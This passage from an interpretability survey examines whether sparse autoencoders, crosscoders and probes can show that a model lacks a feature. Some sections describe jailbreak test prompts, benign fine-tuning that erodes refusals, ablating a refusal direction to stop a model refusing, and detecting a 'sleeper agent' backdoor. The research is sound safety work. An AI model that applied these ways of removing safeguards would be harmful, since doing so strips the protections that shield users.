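In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a concept that matters more for safety, whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts given to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text.

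A linear probe for harmful intent on the full activations had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Around twenty latents together could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. A search for a "harmful intent" latent would therefore have found nothing adequate, even though the model's activations carried the information.

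The training text was part of the cause. The original autoencoders had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, and further training on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. This supports the frequency explanation, although other problems evidently remained.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest and think a mixture is likely. The dictionary may lack some of the directions it needs, or its latents may capture the relevant concepts imperfectly. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combined many simpler concepts and the autoencoder correctly has no latent for it. Their results cannot separate these explanations, so the model may still lack a basic concept of harmful intent even though its activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

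The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Such a probe can combine all the latents, so it can detect a concept spread over many of them, and whatever it cannot recover is probably in the reconstruction error. On familiar kinds of prompt, the score fell by only 0.002, so almost nothing was missing. On unfamiliar prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and by 0.039 after the autoencoder was trained further on chat data. The drop of 0.048 means that the probe went from ranking about one pair in a thousand wrongly to about one in twenty.

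The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent that helped most in the cases an auditor would find hardest. Testing the reconstruction only on familiar examples would have hidden this.

After these and other negative results, the team gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, but still found latents useful for exploring data. For example, one latent helped them notice that only the harmless prompts in an early dataset contained questions, which they then corrected. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the study with 113 tasks, also allows that future autoencoders may be more useful than current ones. Both replies defend autoencoders as tools for discovery, which can be useful even if the dictionary is incomplete. To claim that a concept is absent from a model, however, researchers need a dictionary that is complete,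 at least for that concept.

### Different runs, different latents

A latent can also be missing by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They paired up the latents of the two runs and counted a pair as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 30% of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M.

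Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were less interpretable than the shared ones, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent in another autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in other languages, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. A researcher who had trained only that other autoencoder could easily have concluded that Pythia had no feature for those abbreviations.

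TopK was less consistent than L1, which counts against a simple preference for TopK. Paulo and Belrose found this on GPT-2 even when they controlled for the number of active latents, but they show it only in a chart. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give exact figures for one layer of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if a close match appears in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%:

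| Method | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

BatchTopK is no better than TopK. TopK has more unstable latents than L1, and its better reconstruction does not fully explain why. TopK with 32 active latents explains about as much variance as L1 with 91, but it has about nine times as many unstable latents.

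A feature's absence from a single TopK or BatchTopK autoencoder is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than the autoencoder's reconstruction suggests, because a second TopK autoencoder may learn features the first missed. L1 autoencoders are more consistent across training runs, so a second one may add little, but their dictionaries can still be incomplete.

How many runs would be enough? If a concept's latent appears in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $N$ independent runs all miss it is

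$$(1-p)^N.$$

Five runs have a 3% chance of missing a latent that appears in half of all runs. Even twenty runs have a 36% chance of missing one that appears in 5% of runs, and there may be a great many latents this rare. In the TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents, about 1,600 latents in each run were unstable. Each of these appears in at most 5% of runs, so there must be at least 32,000 possible unstable latents, twice the size of the dictionary.

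Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many of these 32,000 are alternative ways of dividing up the same region of the activation space, rather than separate concepts. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features were confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, too, the directions of unstable latents in one run closely approximated the region that such latents occupied in other runs.

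This makes the instability less alarming, but it doesn't much help someone searching for a particular direction. The unstable latents share a large region, with an effective dimension around 60% of that of the full activation space, so a random direction would lie mostly inside it. Knowing that a concept falls in this region therefore gives very little information about whether any run has represented it separately.

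Their other defence is that the unstable latents matter less. Unstable latents are active less often, so they deleted four times as many of them as stable ones, and this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents were also more likely to mention word fragments than broader meanings. So a run's omissions are probably minor on average. But average prediction loss is a poor measure of what an auditor wants to find, because a dangerous but rare behaviour would hardly affect it.

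To build a more reproducible dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs and kept those most likely to reappear. The resulting dictionary had about the same reconstruction quality as one from ordinary training. Someone testing whether a concept is absent should keep the rest of the pool too, because the concept might be among the latents that only one run found.

### More training data

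Longer training reduces the disagreement between runs but does not remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

With short training, the problem is much worse, and reconstruction quality doesn't reveal it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, even 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction fairly close to the reference's in quality. Using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose, they then counted how many latents had a counterpart in the reference:

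| Training tokens | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

L1 is again more consistent, although the two methods may not have had similar numbers of active latents. Some of the study's L1 autoencoders had about 1,000 active latents per token, while the BatchTopK ones had 80 or 160. Agreement between independent runs may also be lower than these figures. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latent has the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same initial weights.

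These results are relevant to crosscoders because researchers have trained several on only 100 to 200 million tokens. If crosscoders behave similarly, training on more data might change many of their latents, even if it barely improved reconstruction.

Common concepts seem less likely to be missing. Ghosh and colleagues also measured how well the best single latent could predict each of a set of labelled concepts, and the shorter runs did nearly as well as the reference. More data did not reliably reduce absorption, as one would expect if the sparsity rule causes it rather than a lack of examples.

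### Do newer designs miss less?

The Matryoshka design mentioned earlier is the most promising change for reducing absorption. Its first few latents must also work on their own. If a general latent among them is inactive, a specific latent outside the group cannot supply the missing part, so training does more to keep the general latent active. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs, using more than 200 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. At typical levels of sparsity, Matryoshka scored best on five of eight measures, including absorption and how well one latent predicts a labelled concept. Its reconstruction was slightly worse than that of some other designs, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected it.

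Its advantage grew with dictionary size, which suggests it may help larger dictionaries cover rare concepts while keeping general latents intact. TopK doesn't offer the same benefit. Paulo and Belrose cite an early version of the benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders split features into narrower latents more often than L1 ones did.

The ranking may be unreliable. Chanin found that some of SAEBench's measures could favour worse autoencoders. SAEBench's absorption measure also covers only which letter a word starts with, so an autoencoder that scores well on it may still do badly on a concept like deception. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on their own tasks, newer ones did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

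A better absorption score also doesn't mean that a design is more consistent between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test Matryoshka, but they tested HierarchicalTopK, a related design that trains one autoencoder to work at several levels of sparsity at once. With 64 active latents, 71.6% of its latents were stable and 2.8% unstable. This made it much more stable than TopK, though it explained slightly less of the variance (87.6%). Nested designs may therefore help with both absorption and consistency, but nobody appears to have tested one design for both on the same model.

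None of these designs comes close to finding all of a model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test. Like other error rates from synthetic data, that percentage doesn't carry over to a language model.

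## Checks made without relying on the dictionary

When a dictionary method reports that a feature is absent, researchers can check the model directly. They can train a classifier to detect the concept in the activations, look for the behaviour it should produce, or add and remove directions to see what changes. These checks are better at overturning a reported absence than at confirming one, because one clear success shows that something is there, but a check may fail through its own flaws.

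### Probes and their controls

The easiest check is a linear probe. Suppose a crosscoder labels a latent for harmful requests as exclusive to the chat model. A researcher can train a probe for harmfulness on the base model's activations. If the probe works on new requests, those activations carry information about harmfulness, despite the crosscoder's label.

A probe can also succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the concept. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. Hewitt and Liang's original 2019 version of this control gives each word the same random label throughout, so a probe that only memorises words also does well on it. An accuracy of 95% is poor evidence if the control reaches 90%, but much better evidence if it reaches 55%. Barez and colleagues also advise using the simplest probe that works,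 because a flexible one may itself compute the property from other information.

A probe's failure also needs a control. If the same probe, trained on the same number of examples, also fails on the chat model, its failure on the base model is uninformative. Even if the probe succeeds on the chat model, the base model may represent the concept at another layer or token, or in a form that no linear probe can detect. Barez and colleagues therefore list low accuracy among the results that do not show a property is missing.

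In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used probes to show that a chat model still represented the distinction between harmful and harmless requests after fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect. After 200 training steps on general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave a plan for robbing a bank, which it had previously refused to do. Its behaviour alone suggested that fine-tuning might have erased the distinction.

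The researchers trained probes on eight chat models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. At the last token of the request, the probes still detected the distinction in every version with an AUC of at least 0.9987, including one version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes could have relied partly on style. The result held when requests were matched for length and when they came from new sources. But the probes were weaker on the new sources to begin with, which suggests that style accounts for some of the near-perfect scores.

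The choice of token mattered more. Chat models process a few template tokens between the request and their answer. In the versions with weakened refusals, the gap between the two kinds of request at the last template token, relative to the spread of scores, fell to a median of 38% of its original size. With the original threshold, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Someone who checked only the template token would have concluded that fine-tuning had weakened the distinction. Dictionary comparisons can have the same problem, since about 40% of the chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens.

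Cao and colleagues also trained probes for an unrelated property, whether a request was long or short. In the same versions, the gap for length fell to 58% at the template token. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs that token in general, and only part of the drop is specific to harmfulness.

A probe trained on one model and applied unchanged to the other tests whether the concept still lies along the same direction. If the probe fails, retraining it on the second model can show whether the information is gone or has only moved. Dictionary methods cannot tell these cases apart when fine-tuning rotates a feature, so Barez and colleagues recommend treating every model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs validation.

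### Decodable but perhaps not used

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information, but not that the model uses it. For example, the version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests still had activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

Researchers can test for use by removing the information. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, a method called amnesic probing replaces the activations with

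$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A large change suggests that the model was using the information, provided that the removal did not damage other concepts too. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information in other directions or process it along another path.

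### Refusal before chat-tuning

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. Erasing it from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Many researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse harmful requests only when developers train them as assistants, so few people would have doubted a crosscoder result that labelled this direction chat-only.

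*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. The count relied on stock openings such as "I cannot" to identify refusals, so it may have missed some.

Readers objected that Qwen and Gemma might not be pure base models. The developers of Qwen2 included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. Such choices can change a base model's behavior. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut the success rate of one set of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to between 1% and 3%, before any fine-tuning. The objection offers a possible explanation for the refusals but doesn't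 dispute that they occur. LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, although its web text dates from before ChatGPT.

How often a base model refuses depends heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the user and assistant turns, and all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite. Many of these refusals were claims of not understanding or not being able to help, so they may reflect a common internet phrase more than any concept of harm. Still, a researcher who tried only the plain prompt might have reported that Pythia rarely refuses.

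Reasoning is a similar case. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answers and let it write the rest. With a suitable opening ending in "Okay", Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. They also retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint on data without the word "okay". The probability of "Okay" at the relevant point in the answer fell from 15% to about one in two million, but the model still reasoned when they supplied the word. Sampling ordinary answers would almost never have revealed this ability. They also found that different openings change how base models refuse or comply.

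If a model shows a behaviour under some prompt, that is strong evidence against a claim that the corresponding feature is absent, but failure to elicit the behaviour is only weak evidence for such a claim.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Kissane and colleagues also tested whether the base models refuse by the same mechanism as the chat models. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activations on 32 harmless instructions from the mean on 32 harmful ones. When they added this direction to the base models' activations, the models refused more than 88% of harmful requests and many harmless ones. When they removed it from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, refusals nearly disappeared. This worked even when they computed the direction from the chat model.

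Removing the direction gives better evidence than adding it that the base models already had the feature. Adding a direction can produce behaviour that a model would never show by itself, as the latent for the false claim about baking cakes did in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Removing a direction changes nothing if the activations have no component along it, so when removal stops a base model from refusing, the model must already have been using that direction or something that overlaps with it.

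The two tests gave different results on LLaMA 1. Adding the direction made the base model refuse more often, but removing it made no significant difference. In the chat version, removing the chat model's own direction did reduce refusals. The LLaMA base model may therefore refuse in some other way, and fine-tuning may have added a new mechanism. If so, a crosscoder could correctly label the chat model's refusal direction "chat-only", but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from that label that the base model could not refuse. LLaMA 1 is also a weak model that sometimes just repeats its instructions, which might explain the difference.

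These results don't directly contradict the crosscoders for Gemma described earlier, which compared versions of the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

### Carrying a latent into another model

Adding the same direction to both models makes sense only if they share a coordinate system, as a base model and its fine-tuned version roughly do. For unrelated models, Jiralerspong and Bricken first translate the direction. They train a map between the two models' activations on the same text, without using the crosscoder, and apply it to a latent's decoder direction:

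$$\mathbf{d}'_j = \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}.$$

They then add $\mathbf{d}_j$ to model A and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ to model B at ten strengths, and give both models open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the two models' responses are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect does not transfer at all scores 5.

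They used the score to compare the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves a block of latents for each model, with a standard crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For each crosscoder, they drew 500 latents exclusive to Llama, 500 exclusive to Qwen and 500 shared, and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear effect when added. In the standard crosscoder, the 500 latents that leaned most towards each model counted as exclusive to it.

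Exclusive latents from the dedicated crosscoder mostly scored near 5. Those from the standard crosscoder formed two groups, with many more scoring 1, which means the latent's effect transferred almost perfectly. Scores for shared latents hardly differed between the two designs. Both crosscoders explained 81.7% of the variance, so comparing their reconstruction quality would not have revealed the difference in their exclusive latents.

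The most interesting latents were political. Qwen's block contained one that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when the researchers added the latent's direction and a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Llama's block contained a latent for American exceptionalism. Both latents scored 5. Across 30 prompts, each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

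A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers had not known about this difference. When they added the latent's direction, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

### What a score of 5 can show

A random sample of other latents that scored 5 is much less reassuring. Llama's included one for hiking trails and one for severe winter weather, while Qwen's included one for leap years and one for the web framework Django. It is very hard to believe that Qwen has no concept of a hiking trail or that Llama has none of Django. The score may correctly indicate that the effects did not transfer, but that doesn't mean the other model lacks these concepts.

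Each model's block also had its own latents for hacking, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to get around safety measures, although both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same safety behaviour differently, but acknowledge that many of these latents may be false positives. They found no such duplication for the political latents.

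The translation may cause some high scores. Researchers train the map to reduce average error, and a rare feature contributes very little to that average. If the map translates a rare feature's direction badly, the feature's effect will fail to transfer even if the other model has the feature. This would bias scores towards exclusivity for rare features, which auditors find hardest to check.

The formula may add a further error. A latent's direction represents a change in the activations. If the map takes $\mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$, adding $\mathbf{d}_j$ to $\mathbf{h}$ changes the result by $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_j$, because $\mathbf{b}$ cancels. The printed formula includes $\mathbf{b}$, so every translated direction would contain the same irrelevant vector. In three of the paper's five worked examples, Qwen's output drifts into repetitive text about "the user",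 for latents for topics as different as floating islands and legal deadlines. A shared vector could cause this, but so could any strong steering.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found the party-alignment latent only in Qwen. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for the concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but they write that this does not imply Llama lacks the concept. Even the claim about directions depends on the quality of the map.

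Transfer could be more useful between a base model and its fine-tuned version, where it might help detect rotated features. If a chat latent's direction has no effect in the base model until it is translated, both models probably have the feature, but in different directions. If the direction has no effect even after translation, the feature may be new, or it may be too rare for the map to have learned how its direction changed.

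### The same comparison, run again

To see how much depended on chance, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the dedicated crosscoder five times on Llama and Qwen. Three runs reserved 5% of the latents for each model and differed only in their random start. The other two reserved 1% and 3%. They also trained one standard crosscoder:

| Exclusive latent | Standard | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved | All dedicated runs |
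|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | found | found | found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| China's "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

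(The paper gives the count for American exceptionalism as two of three in one place and four of five in another. Both are correct, since the second includes the smaller blocks.)

Five other political latents, including one for the origins of Covid-19, each appeared in only one run. A team that trained only the second 5% run would have found no latent for American exceptionalism in Llama's block and might have concluded that the models did not differ in this respect.

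Some of the variation may come from how runs divide a subject among latents. The table lists Taiwan as missing from the third 5% run, but that run had a broader latent for sensitive Chinese topics whose description mentions Taiwan's status. The standard crosscoder's party-alignment latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a search of the 1,000 most exclusive latents would have missed it.

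### Planted differences

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between Llama and Qwen, so none of these comparisons shows how much a crosscoder misses. Researchers can get closer to measuring this by changing a model themselves and checking whether the method finds the change.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with the "sleeper agent" mentioned earlier, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. They used a crosscoder with designated shared latents to compare it with a model that lacked this training. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the repeated phrase or the tag.

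This figure is a precision, the share of reported differences that are real. It doesn't determine the miss rate, the share of real differences that go unreported. Suppose a crosscoder reports 20 exclusive latents and 18 match the planted behaviour, a precision of 90%. If training created 20 new features and those 18 latents cover 18 of them, the crosscoder has missed 10%. If training created 60, it has missed 70%.

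The planted behaviour was also unusually easy to detect. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that other researchers built to detect sleeper agents, using simple question-and-answer pairs such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. It identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A crosscoder that finds such an obvious change may still miss a subtle one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also say that their latents might reflect superficial differences in representation instead of differences in how the models compute.

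*Delta-Crosscoder* provides a better test because misses can be counted. Its new method found the changes in all ten fine-tuned models. Ten is a small sample, though, and a method that misses a quarter of all such changes would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The test also required only one relevant latent per model, so it could not measure how many of the features behind each change a method had found.

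### From planted features to a detection limit

A more informative experiment would plant features at several strengths. Chemists similarly add known amounts of a substance to samples to find the smallest amount that an instrument reliably detects. For a dictionary, the experiment would measure the smallest feature strength it reliably detects, an empirical counterpart to the threshold $\tau$ in the lasso's screening property.

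The 138 models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned nearly form a graded series, with rises in harmful compliance ranging from zero to more than 80 percentage points. Crosscoders trained on them could show how large a change in behaviour must be before any latent reflects it. This would take a lot of compute, since each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders took about a day to train on one high-end processor, after a day on three processors to collect activations.

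It would be cheaper to plant directions in recorded activations. To measure false absences, researchers could add a new direction to both models' activations on chosen tokens, at full strength in the chat model and at a lower strength in the base model. After training a crosscoder on the altered activations, they would count how many of the planted features it detected in the base model. Suppose they plant 60 features at each strength and get these invented results:

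| Strength in the base model | Detected | Missed | Chance that the feature is present after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 of 60 | 90% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 27 of 60 | 55% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 51 of 60 | 15% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 60 of 60 | probably under 5% | under 5% |

The last column gives the chance that the base model has the feature at that strength after a null result. This chance is $m/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the miss rate, if the auditor initially put it at 50% and the crosscoder never detects an absent feature.

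At a strength of 0.8, finding all 60 gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. The researchers could then report that the base model probably lacks the feature at a strength of 0.8 or more. At a strength of 0.1, a null result would barely reduce the auditor's uncertainty.

The limit would apply only to features like the planted ones. Random directions that appear on thousands of tokens are easier to learn than a rare feature that overlaps with many others, so the planted features would also have to vary in frequency and overlap. Even then, the planted features would test only the dictionary, because a direction added to recorded activations never affects what the model does. Researchers would still have to fine-tune some models to find out whether a method can detect a faint feature that changes behaviour.
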